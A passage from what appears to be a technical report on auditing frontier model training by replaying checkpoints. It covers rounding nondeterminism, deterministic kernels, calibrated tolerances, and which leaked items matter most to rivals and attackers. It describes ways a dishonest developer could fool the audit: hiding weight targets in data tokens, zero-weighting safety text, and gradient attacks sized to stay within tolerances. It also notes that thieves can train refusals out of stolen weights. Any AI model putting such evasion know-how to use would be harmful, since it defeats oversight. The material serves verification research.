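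| Part of the program | What it may read | How the inspector can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass and loss | Weights and batch | Broad review of the code |
| Backward pass | Loss, weights and batch | Comparison with a version known to be correct |
| Update rule | Gradients | Short code with a size limit |

The update rule is the easiest to check. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting it to 10,000 characters of Python, including calls to standard libraries. That is ample for AdamW but can hold at most about 8 KB of hidden data, compared with 2 TB for the example model's weights. The inspector can replace the developer's backward pass with an independent implementation, because the forward pass and the loss determine the correct gradient. A developer with heavily optimized code could submit a second version in the required structure, and the inspector could check that the two versions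 give similar outputs.

Baker and colleagues call their formula slightly simplified, and several common training methods do not fit it as written:

- AdamW's weight decay depends on the current weights as well as the gradients. Adding a penalty to the loss does not have the same effect, because AdamW would normalize the penalty's gradient along with the rest.
- Router biases, which DeepSeek-V4 adjusts with an update speed of 0.001, do not come from gradients.
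- QK-Clip, which *Motif 3* (2026) describes, adjusts query and key weights to keep attention scores from growing too large. It leaves the value weights unchanged.
- Choosing experts with older weights, as DeepSeek-V4 does after a jump in the loss, makes the gradient depend on an earlier state as well as the current one.
- When DeepSeek-V4 trains with weights rounded to 4 bits, it passes the gradient through the rounding step as if the rounding had not happened. The exact gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so a strict test would reject this standard method.

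An inspector could allow such exceptions individually and keep each one narrow. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, 58 layers have a trained router with 384 experts. With one bias per expert, that is 22,272 biases in a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The inspector could let the bias update change only those biases, and only by small amounts. For QK-Clip, the inspector could allow changes only to the query and key matrices.

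The forward pass and the loss are much harder to restrict, because they need to read both the weights and the batch. A loss designed to deceive can still produce genuine gradients. For example, if a model has one weight w and the loss is ½(w − 1)², the gradient is w − 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight moves from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and every step fits the required structure even though the developer chose the target of 1 in advance.

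For a large model, the developer would have to hide the targets somewhere, such as in the training data. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can encode about 17.6 bits, enough for one 16-bit weight. One batch of the example run could therefore carry targets for 20 million weights, and 50,000 batches, or 5 percent of the run, could carry them for the whole model. These batches would look nothing like ordinary text, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking token frequencies for such anomalies. They also suggest checking whether most gradients are unusually similar, as would happen if every step pulled the weights towards the same target.

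A subtler program could leave the data unchanged but alter how much each part counts toward the loss. Training code often excludes some tokens from the loss, such as the user's questions in a dialogue. A developer could likewise give zero weight to all of its declared safety text. The text would still appear in the committed batches and the replay would match, even though the model had learned almost nothing from it.

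To rule this out, the inspector needs some way to check the forward pass and the loss. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI model could review the code, or that formal verification could prove some of its properties, although they warn that formal methods may severely restrict how developers write programs. The forward pass also contains the architectural details that tensor shapes don't determine, which the developer may most want to protect. A developer whose model mostly follows a published design could reduce this conflict between inspection and secrecy by building on public code, so that only the changes need a confidential review.

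## Kernels, parallelism layout and rounding

Two runs with the same starting weights, data, architecture and settings can produce different bits because computers round almost every result, and the rounding depends on the software and chips. To replay a run exactly, an inspector therefore needs a description of the developer's engineering as well as its model. An inspector who accepts results within a tolerance needs much less of that description but may accept some false records.

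### Why the same mathematics gives different bits

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order of its steps:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Training consists largely of long sums that many chips share. Suppose a gradient is the sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1. A single chip that adds from left to right gets 1. If two chips each add two neighbouring numbers and then combine their subtotals, they get 0. If one chip adds the first and third numbers and the other adds the second and fourth, they get 2, the correct sum. Real gradients rarely cancel this exactly, and the difference is usually in the last few digits.

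Within a chip, the kernel determines the order of additions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that standard libraries choose among many kernels based on the chip and the matrix shapes. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some software also times several kernels and keeps the fastest. Kernels that use atomic additions add each subtotal as soon as it is ready, so the order can change even when the same chip repeats the same operation. Such kernels are common in the backward pass of attention.

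Results also depend on the chip. NVIDIA's matrix units, called tensor cores, cut off digits during addition in ways that differ between generations and that the company has not officially documented. Chips and compilers may also differ in whether they round a calculation such as a × b + c once or twice. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 gives 0.0021 if only the final result is rounded, but 0 if the product is rounded first. Donaghy and colleagues add that Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

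Across chips, the order of addition depends on the parallelism layout. With data parallelism, each group of chips computes the gradient for part of the batch, often in several smaller portions called micro-batches. Tensor parallelism divides single matrix multiplications among chips, and context parallelism divides long sequences. Each division creates different subtotals. A communication library then combines them using a method that depends on the message size, the number of chips and the network.

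Small differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. The number format also matters. When Rhyner and colleagues divided Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, among four chips instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

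### What each kind of replay needs

| Detail | Exact replay with ordinary software | Replay within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Library and compiler versions | Same | May differ |
| Kernels and the rule for choosing them | Same | May differ |
| Chip model | Usually the same | May differ |
| Division of work among chips and micro-batches | Same | May differ |
| Order in which chips add gradients | Same | May differ |
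| Number formats | Same | Same |
| Random draws | Same | Same |

The last two rows apply to both kinds because changing them usually has a much larger effect than changing the order of addition. Su and colleagues tested their check on a developer that declared 32-bit arithmetic but secretly used 16-bit, and it rejected every such interval. Random draws need care because the same seed does not always give the same numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that PyTorch, a common training library, gave identical draws on five chip models only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. Donaghy and colleagues solved this by calculating each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

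The developer has to prepare for an exact replay before the run starts, because an ordinary training log does not record the order of atomic additions. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, has a deterministic mode that adds about 2 percent to the running time, according to a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues. This mode reproduces the same bits only if the chips and the layout stay the same. If the example run used 10,000 chips, the most direct exact replay would also need 10,000, though only for about a minute per segment at the ideal rate.

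An inspector can replay a segment on a smaller cluster that does the work of each original chip in turn. Gensyn designed Open-1B's training for this. Its replay program needs the number of chips, their division into servers, and the number of micro-batches per chip. The original run used six servers with eight chips each, and in the main phase each chip processed six micro-batches per step. A single replay device computes the 288 gradients for each step one after another. It adds the six from each chip, then the eight chips in each server, and finally combines the six servers in the same pairs as the original run.

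### Making the results identical

Srivastava and colleagues proposed training in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between chips first appear in the lowest digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies close to the boundary between two rounded values. If one chip computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs the direction in which it rounded, and the replay machine follows the log in close cases.

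With this log, all pairings of three NVIDIA chip models produced identical weights. The tests covered training a 23-million-weight image classifier from scratch and fine-tuning a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. Compared with training without rounding and logging, training with them took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The slowdown would probably be larger for a frontier model, because an H100 does ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate.

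The log is also very large, at 18 MB for one GPT-2 step of 512 tokens, or about 35 KB per token. At that rate, a segment of the example run would need a 70 TB log, almost six times the size of a checkpoint, and a model larger than GPT-2 would need more per token. The replay used at most about 25 of the logged decisions per step, but the developer could not reliably predict which ones the replay would need.

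The log also gives a dishonest developer some freedom. If *n* rounding decisions are close enough for the replay to follow the log either way, the developer can choose among 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a weak attack, because each model results from the declared data and settings. They leave what a developer could achieve this way to future work.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the order of addition, as part of a system for settling disputes between hired trainers. They object that differences between chips are not guaranteed to stay in the extra digits that rounding removes. Their library, RepOps, needs no rounding log. It computes different entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms that make up each entry one at a time, in a fixed order.

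The slowdown from RepOps varied widely. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 percent longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, but 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126 percent longer on an A100 with more memory. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic on one chip at a time. Open-1B later extended the method to 48 chips and 8-bit arithmetic. Its training was 5.2 times slower than with ordinary 16-bit software on six servers, and 6.8 times slower on one.

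A fixed order slows the whole run, because the original training has to use the same slow kernels as the replay. Thirty random draws cover only 0.3 percent of the example run. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown of all its training to make that small part easier to check.

Rhyner and colleagues found a method that needs less computation for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which sums often need no rounding. Each value is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by a scale shared across a block of 32 numbers. Before scaling, the product of two values is always a multiple of 0.25 and at most 36 in magnitude, or 144 units of 0.25. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so it can hold any whole number of these units up to about 16.8 million. If all the scales are equal, a sum of up to 116,000 products is therefore exact in any order.

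Blocks with different scales use up the digits faster, so the CertiSum system checks during the run whether the ordinary result is certain to be exact. If not, it recomputes it with a slower exact method. It uses the exact method from the start for attention and almost all weight gradients, where the check would rarely succeed. Training Qwen3-8B for 200 steps gave identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and also under different layouts on AMD chips. For three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, each step on the larger inputs tested took 12 to 61 percent longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, but was still faster than the 16-bit baselines. On smaller inputs, steps took up to 77 percent longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic.

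This is the most promising exact method for large runs, but 200 steps is not many. The method also depends on the 4-bit format, because fewer sums fit into the accumulator without rounding in formats with more digits. A developer that trains in 8 or 16 bits would have to change its number format as well as its kernels.

Other methods focus on running models. Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, give a request the same answer whatever other requests the chip processes with it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that they reduce matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 percent, while Rhyner and colleagues list an overall running time of 1.6 to 2.1 times the original. The two figures probably cover different parts of the work. Two related systems, TBIK and IsoExec, also keep results the same when the degree of tensor parallelism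 changes, with overheads of 22 to 63 percent and 25 percent respectively. None of the three is listed as covering the backward pass, so they could help to repeat reinforcement-learning rollouts but not weight updates.

The closest evidence from the frontier is DeepSeek-V4, whose training software *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes as batch-invariant and deterministic from end to end. This suggests a developer can prepare a very large run for exact repetition, at least on the same kind of hardware. An inspector without the same chips might eventually be able to imitate them in software. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce tensor core results bit for bit on ordinary processors.

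### Calibrating a tolerance

OVIG, Su and colleagues' protocol, allows the developer and the inspector to use different chips and kernels. Before the audited training begins, the inspector's side trains honestly for a few intervals and replays them on several kinds of chip. For each entry of the gradient, it records the largest difference between these results. It then takes the percentiles of these differences and multiplies each by three to set the limits for the audit.

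In an audit, the inspector replays an interval and computes two gradients on the same batch, one from the replayed end weights and one from the recorded end weights. The entry-by-entry differences between them must stay within the limit for each percentile. This is stricter than limiting only the overall distance. Suppose a gradient has a million entries and honest replays differ by 0.001 in each, which gives an overall distance of 1. If a dishonest developer changes one entry by 0.9, the distance rises only to about 1.3, well within a limit of 3, but the largest single difference is now 0.9, which exceeds its limit of 0.003.

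The inspector can save time by checking a random sample of entries. In one test, sampling 200,000 of 24.9 million entries made the percentile calculation about 200 times faster. But a sample of that size would include any particular altered entry less than 1 percent of the time, so sampling is better at detecting changes that affect many entries.

The experiments used ten chip models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They covered fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, as well as an older language model, an image classifier and an image generator. Even without the threefold safety margin, the check rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps. With the margin, it rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest intervals when its limits had been calibrated on a different dataset. If each segment independently had a 1.1 percent chance of rejection, a check of thirty segments would reject at least one from an honest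 developer about 28 percent of the time. The inspector's side should therefore calibrate the limits on the developer's own data and model.

The protocol added 14.3 percent to training compute when each of five committee members replayed 5 percent of the run. The figure comes from fine-tuning a single matrix of Qwen3-4B and excludes calibration. None of the models tested was a mixture of experts, in which a tiny rounding difference can send a token to another expert, so honest runs of such models could differ more. Su and colleagues acknowledge that limits may not carry over after substantial changes to the model or hardware.

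| Method | Tested on | Largest model tested | Extra running time | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | Training and fine-tuning | 117 million weights | 20–40% for training, 30–70% for replay | None |
| RepOps on one chip, Arun and colleagues | Training, fine-tuning and inference | 8 billion (1 billion for full training) | 67% for 1 billion weights on an A100 | None |
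| RepOps on 48 chips, Donaghy and colleagues | A full pre-training run | 1.6 billion | 420–580% | None |
| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | 200 steps of training | 8 billion for identical bits, 14 billion for speed | 12–77% | None |
| OVIG, Su and colleagues | Mainly fine-tuning | 4 billion, with up to about 1 billion trained | 14.3%, including the audit | Within calibrated limits |

### What a looser tolerance lets through

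Srivastava and colleagues measured the distance between the final weights of two training runs. It averaged 1.1 when only the chip model differed and 133.2 when the order of the data differed.

An inspector who accepts any of these chips needs a tolerance above 1.1. If the inspector allows ten times the honest error, as SciCheck did, the tolerance is 11. A record made with a different data order would still exceed that by a factor of 12 and fail the check. But a dishonest developer could move the weights by up to about 11 in any direction and pass. If an honest developer discloses the chip model, kernels and layout, and its software is deterministic, the honest error falls to zero and the inspector can require an exact match.

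These distances come from complete runs of small models, and both would be smaller over a single segment. The harm from a distance of 11 also depends on its direction. Random rounding errors spread over the whole model and partly cancel, but a dishonest developer can use the entire permitted distance to change one behaviour.

Su and colleagues tested this by mixing an extra gradient into normal training, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen example. They made the extra gradient as strong as each check allowed. Against a limit on the distance between end weights, the attack on Qwen3-4B changed the following share of the chosen answers:

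| Steps between checkpoints | Limit on weight distance | OVIG's gradient limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

Differences between honest runs build up over the steps between checkpoints, so the inspector has to allow a larger distance when checkpoints are further apart. On an image classifier, the attack succeeded against the distance limit 60 percent of the time even with one step between checkpoints. The attackers chose examples on which the model was nearly undecided, so a small change was enough. Changing a confident prediction or adding a complicated hidden behaviour would take a larger change.

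The choice of measurement therefore matters as much as the size of the tolerance. For single-step intervals on Qwen3-4B, the extra gradient that OVIG allowed was only about a hundredth as strong as the one the distance limit allowed, and OVIG did not require the same chips or kernels. This makes the trade-off between disclosure and security much less severe, though Su and colleagues tested only one family of attacks designed to stay inside the limits.

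### What layout and kernels reveal

The layout shows the size of the cluster and, combined with the step time, how efficiently the developer uses its chips. Suppose the example run's layout lists 8,192 H100s and its dates show that each step took 2 seconds. A step takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ in that time, so the run used about 37 percent of their peak rate. A rival could compare this with its own efficiency and estimate how quickly the developer could train its next model.

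The layout also shows which exchanges the developer keeps within a server and which it sends over the slower network between servers. In Open-1B's tests, ordinary software used 40.5 percent of the chips' peak rate on one server but only 26.6 percent on six, mainly because communication was slow. A rival who saw similar numbers for a confidential run would learn where the bottleneck was and how well the developer had dealt with it.

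Kernels are more directly useful to a rival, because someone with the same chips could run them without understanding how they work. In the same tests, the 16-bit RepOps kernels reached 3.3 percent of the peak rate on one server, about a twelfth of the rate of the ordinary kernels. Part of the gap comes from computing in a fixed order, but the gap still gives an idea of how much training speed depends on kernels.

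Disclosing exact version numbers also creates a security risk. An attacker who knows which versions of libraries, drivers and network software the developer uses can look up their published weaknesses or search for new ones. If the replay only has to match within a tolerance, the cluster can run the inspector's software, so the developer does not have to disclose its own versions. Using a slower reference version of the developer's program could also avoid this disclosure.

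An inspector may have good reason to want some of this information, because checking for undeclared work requires estimating how much computing the declared work should have needed. According to Baker and colleagues, predicting the best efficiency a workload can achieve on a given cluster, and the power it would draw, is an open problem. Knowing the layout and kernels would make this prediction easier, and hiding them would make it easier for a developer to pass off undeclared work as inefficiency.

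An exact replay can also confirm guesses about a layout that the developer tries to hide. Someone with the checkpoints, data, deterministic program and right chips could replay a segment under several plausible layouts. If only one reproduced the recorded bits, it would almost certainly be the right one. Exact summation like CertiSum's prevents this, because every layout gives the same bits. The developer can then keep its layout secret, and the inspector can still require an exact match.

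## Which items are worth most to a rival or an attacker

A developer that agrees to a replay has to decide which leaks it could tolerate, as would states if they inspected one another's training runs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state that shows enough to prove its compliance may fear it has made itself less secure. They regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements on AI.

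An item has competitive value if a rival could use it to save money or time, or to build a better product. It has security value if someone could use it to cause harm or to attack the developer. A grader that scores spreadsheets may have taken experts months to build, but nobody could do much damage with it. A list of unfixed weaknesses in the developer's network has no value as a product, but it would greatly help an attacker break in.

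### Four tests

Four questions help to estimate both kinds of value:

- Can the holder use the item at once, or only with other things that are hard to get?
- What would it cost to recreate the item without stealing it?
- How long does it stay useful?
- How much of it is already public?

How much an item is worth depends on who holds it. A secret kernel is immediately useful to a company with thousands of the right chips, but useless to a criminal with a laptop.

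How much of each item enters the replay cluster also matters. Every checkpoint contains the whole model, so a single leak could expose all of the developer's weights but only a sample of its data and tasks.

### Weights and optimizer state

RAND, an American research organisation, called model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work in a 2024 study of how to secure them. The weights result from the company's spending on data, methods and computing, and a thief can use them without repeating any of that spending. The example model's 2 TB of 16-bit weights would fit into four servers with eight H100s each. A thief could fit them into one server by rounding them to 4 bits, losing some quality.

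The cost of recreating the weights depends on what the rival already has. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for DeepSeek-V3's final run cost $5.6 million, or about $2 per GPU hour. At 37 percent of the chips' peak rate, the example run takes about 4.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $9 million at that price. A run a hundred times larger would cost about $900 million.

These figures cover only the final run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 study, notes that DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and cites analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. A rival that steals the weights gets the result of the whole investment if it lacks similar data, methods and chips, but saves little more than the cost of a final run if it already has them.

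An established company could hardly sell a stolen model openly, but it could secretly train its own model on the stolen one's answers. This technique, called distillation, can take very little computing. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its computing.

Rivals can also distil a model through ordinary paid access. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a blog post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. If the claim is right, rivals can get some of a model's competitive value just by using it. This makes stealing the weights less valuable, except for capabilities that the developer does not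 offer to the public.

To a thief, a late pre-training checkpoint is worth nearly as much as the final pre-trained weights, but an early checkpoint or the optimizer state is worth little.

### How fast a lead wears off

A stolen model loses competitive value as others learn to build equally good ones with less computing. Researchers measure this by how much the computing needed for a given level of capability falls each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a fivefold reduction per year for the LLaMA family of models. The highest of these estimates is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress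 Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which is based on the models that reached each level with the least computing between 2023 and 2025.

Epoch AI's review found published estimates ranging from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. Its author's own guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The last column of the table applies each rate to the example run, which would take one H100 about 190 years at the ideal rate.

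| Estimate | Gain per year | Chip-years needed to match the example run one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times (1.5 to 64) | 67 (3 to 130) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5 times (2 to 10) | 38 (19 to 95) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | 19 (4 to 95) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 3 to 12 |

The estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, while MIRI's figure also includes post-training and measures how quickly followers catch up. Followers can learn from the leading models, for example through distillation, so their costs may fall faster than the leader's. The figures also depend on a rival having access to the new methods. Still, any rate in the middle of the table means a stolen model loses most of its replacement value within a year.

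By the same estimates, the methods themselves appear to be worth a great deal. If a developer is one year ahead and the gain is tenfold, a rival that obtained all of its methods and data could cut the computing for its next run by 90 percent. On a run that would otherwise cost $900 million, the rival would save $810 million, or about $580 million if the gain is 2.8 times. Unlike the saving from stolen weights, this saving could recur in later runs until the rival would have found the methods anyway.

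Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more strategically valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. But a replay brings only part of a developer's methods into the cluster.

### Data, tasks and graders

Researchers disagree about which part of the methods brings the efficiency gains. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of them come from better data. DeepSeek-V3's architecture has much in common with that of GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. If efficiency had risen tenfold per year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which an Epoch AI author finds hard to explain by architecture and optimizers alone.

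*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale experiment that combined older and newer model designs with older and newer public datasets. Taken at face value, its results mean that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data. But the write-up calls that interpretation naive, and small models may not show what matters in large ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead attributes most of the gains in pre-training to a few changes that help more as computing power grows. The two largest were the move from an older type of network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating the trend to 10²³. In the online discussion *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, a co-author warned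 readers not to conclude that data must account for the rest.

Both explanations suggest that data is worth more to a rival than most architectural secrets. This follows directly if data brings most of the gains. If a few large changes bring them instead, rivals already know about those changes, because researchers published both the transformer and the rule for balancing model size and the amount of training data.

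Developers' spending supports a high rank for data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including reinforcement-learning environments, and that Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion. A rival with a copy of the finished data could skip much of the work of producing it. But the spending is uneven across types of data. Most web text in a pre-training batch is available to anyone, and public datasets now include text that a classifier has selected for quality. Commissioned answers, synthetic text and licensed collections are much harder to replace.

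Reinforcement-learning tasks with their environments and graders do well on the first two tests. A rival can train its own model on them, even one with a different architecture, and they take skilled people a long time to build. Millidge doubts that experts could write tasks for every human skill, because the work would be extremely expensive and slow. But tasks lose value as models learn to solve them, so a set that challenges this year's models may be nearly worthless for next year's.

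### Architecture, schedules and engineering

DeepSeek and MiniMax have published detailed descriptions of very large models, so a rival can start from a working design. A secret architecture usually adds a modest improvement to what is already public, though an unpublished advance as important as the transformer would add more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between the value of an idea and the difficulty of stealing it. They mention that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

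Schedules are even less valuable. Their best values depend on the model, the data and the batch size. Published values give a rival a good starting point, and a competent rival could tune them with small trial runs. Knowing the developer's learning rate would save some of those runs but wouldn't make the rival's model much better.

Good kernels and a good layout save money on every run. If a rival raised its use of its chips from 37 to 45 percent of the peak rate, it would need 18 percent less chip time. That would save about $1.6 million on the example run and about $160 million on a run a hundred times larger. However, the rival would need similar chips to benefit, and the advantage shrinks when a new generation of chips requires new kernels.

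### When a leak becomes dangerous

Suppose a developer has found that its model can plan serious cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, filter what users send, and limit full access to people it has checked. A thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids the filters and access checks, and can remove the refusals with further training. A checkpoint from before the safety training may never have learned to refuse.

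If the weights are already public, leaking them from the replay cluster adds nothing to this danger. The developer would need to protect only what it has not released, such as its data or a newer checkpoint. For an unreleased model, the added danger depends on how far its capabilities exceed those of the best public models, and on which capabilities those are. An ability to find weaknesses in widely used software could create a new threat, unlike a slight improvement in writing marketing copy.

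That gap closes as public models improve, so the estimates in the table matter for security too. A few months' head start could be more serious in biology than in software. Software companies can repair a weakness once they know about it, and may use similar models to find it before attackers do, but developing protection against a new pathogen would probably take much longer.

Training data is usually less dangerous than the weights, because most of it is public. It can matter more if it contains hazardous material that isn't public, such as expert instructions written for safety tests or a collection of unpublished software weaknesses. Someone could use such text without any AI chips, and a single page might be enough to do harm.

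Some reinforcement-learning material falls between data and weights in value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that post-training methods are relatively cheap, so small teams could use them to strengthen public models. A set of environments that teaches a model to break into networks could therefore be dangerous even without the developer's weights, if a public model is good enough to learn from it.

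Network plans, software versions and access procedures matter to an attacker mainly because they could help him steal the weights or stop the developer's work. If they do, they could be worth nearly as much to him as the weights until the developer fixes the weakness they expose.

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to attack weights and five levels of protection, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A system at the highest level, Security Level 5, could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for reaching that level in AI data centres. A developer that meets the standard would lose much of the benefit if it sent late checkpoints to a less protected replay cluster.

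The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same five levels to methods and lists 44 ways to steal them. Under this scheme, a developer can choose different levels for different items, such as the fourth for weights and the second for methods. That choice would be reasonable if the developer considers its weights the more likely target.

### What developers choose to publish

Developers' decisions about what to publish are further evidence of which items are worth most. Developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek release their weights and describe their architecture. DeepSeek has also released some of its kernels, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives the learning rates. Such developers usually withhold the training data and the details of how they prepared it. Olmo 3 and Open-1B are exceptions, but openness was a main purpose of those projects.

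Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their models, mainly to report safety tests. The cards usually describe the training data only in general terms and omit the number of weights, architectural details and training schedules. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out such details, but did not say which reason applied to which item.

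Both groups of developers protect their data, perhaps because it is worth more to a rival than architecture and possibly more than weights. They may also be trying to avoid lawsuits. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for using their work without permission, and a detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs. A leaked list of copied books might cost a developer a lot of money even if it were of no use to a rival.

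A developer may also release expensive weights for strategic reasons, such as attracting users, recruiting researchers or weakening competitors that charge for theirs. It expects to gain from the release, so the release is not evidence that the weights have no value. Closed developers may likewise withhold ordinary details simply because publishing them brings no benefit.

### Thefts and lawsuits

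The best-documented theft is of engineering secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents while founding a company in China to train large models. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) lists the subjects: Google's own chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a special network card. Prosecutors said documents indicated plans to replicate and upgrade Google's platform.

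A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The espionage counts were later set aside, but the seven trade-secret convictions stood, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

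The case shows that Ding considered infrastructure documents worth a serious risk, but not that they were worth more than weights, since he may just have taken what he could reach. His lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them. The restitution is also a poor measure of the documents' value, because courts generally base it on losses the victim can prove.

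In another case, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees to obtain source code and other secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June the judge dismissed the suit for a second time and did not allow xAI to amend it again. She found that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The court never had to decide what the alleged secrets were worth. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that this would have been difficult because an outsider can rarely show that a particular stolen file influenced a finished model. Court records are therefore likely to understate how much rivals gain from stolen methods and data.

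Thieves may also look for ideas that people can explain in conversation. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The charge is unproven, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

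### What a thief can do with a recipe

Some researchers think the danger from stolen methods is easy to overstate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with enough computing, data and engineering talent to use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to expect some thieves to benefit much more than others. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over the same period. A thief with a small cluster might therefore gain little from a method that saves a frontier developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

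Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This protects a developer from small rivals, but it makes stolen results more valuable to a rival with a large cluster, which can skip the expensive experiments the developer ran to find out what works.

Engineers also know things they never write down or put in code, such as which irregularities in the loss they can ignore and what to try when a run starts to fail. A rival who steals a schedule does not learn from it when to depart from it. But engineers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. The xAI lawsuit concerned eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

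These limits apply mostly to schedules, architecture and kernels. Someone who steals finished weights needs only a few servers and ordinary engineering skill to run them. A thief who cannot use a method could also sell it to a company or state that can.

### A ranking

For an unreleased frontier model, the most plausible order is:

| Rank | Item | Competitive value | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|
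| 1 | Final weights and late checkpoints | High | Very high if the model has restricted capabilities |
| 2 | Reinforcement-learning tasks, environments and graders | High | Usually low, high if they teach attacks |
| 3 | Selected, synthetic and licensed data, and the mixture | High | Usually low, high for unpublished hazardous text |
| 4 | Kernels, layout and cluster software | Medium | Medium, mainly as a way to reach the weights |
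| 5 | Architecture | Low to medium | Low |
| 6 | Schedules and other settings | Low | Very low |
| 7 | Early checkpoints and ordinary web text | Low | Low |
| 8 | Optimizer state | Very low | Very low |

The top and bottom rows are the most certain. Weights rank first because they are usable immediately, they contain the results of almost everything else in the table, and every checkpoint contains all of them. The optimizer state ranks last because hardly anyone except an inspector needs to continue the original run exactly.

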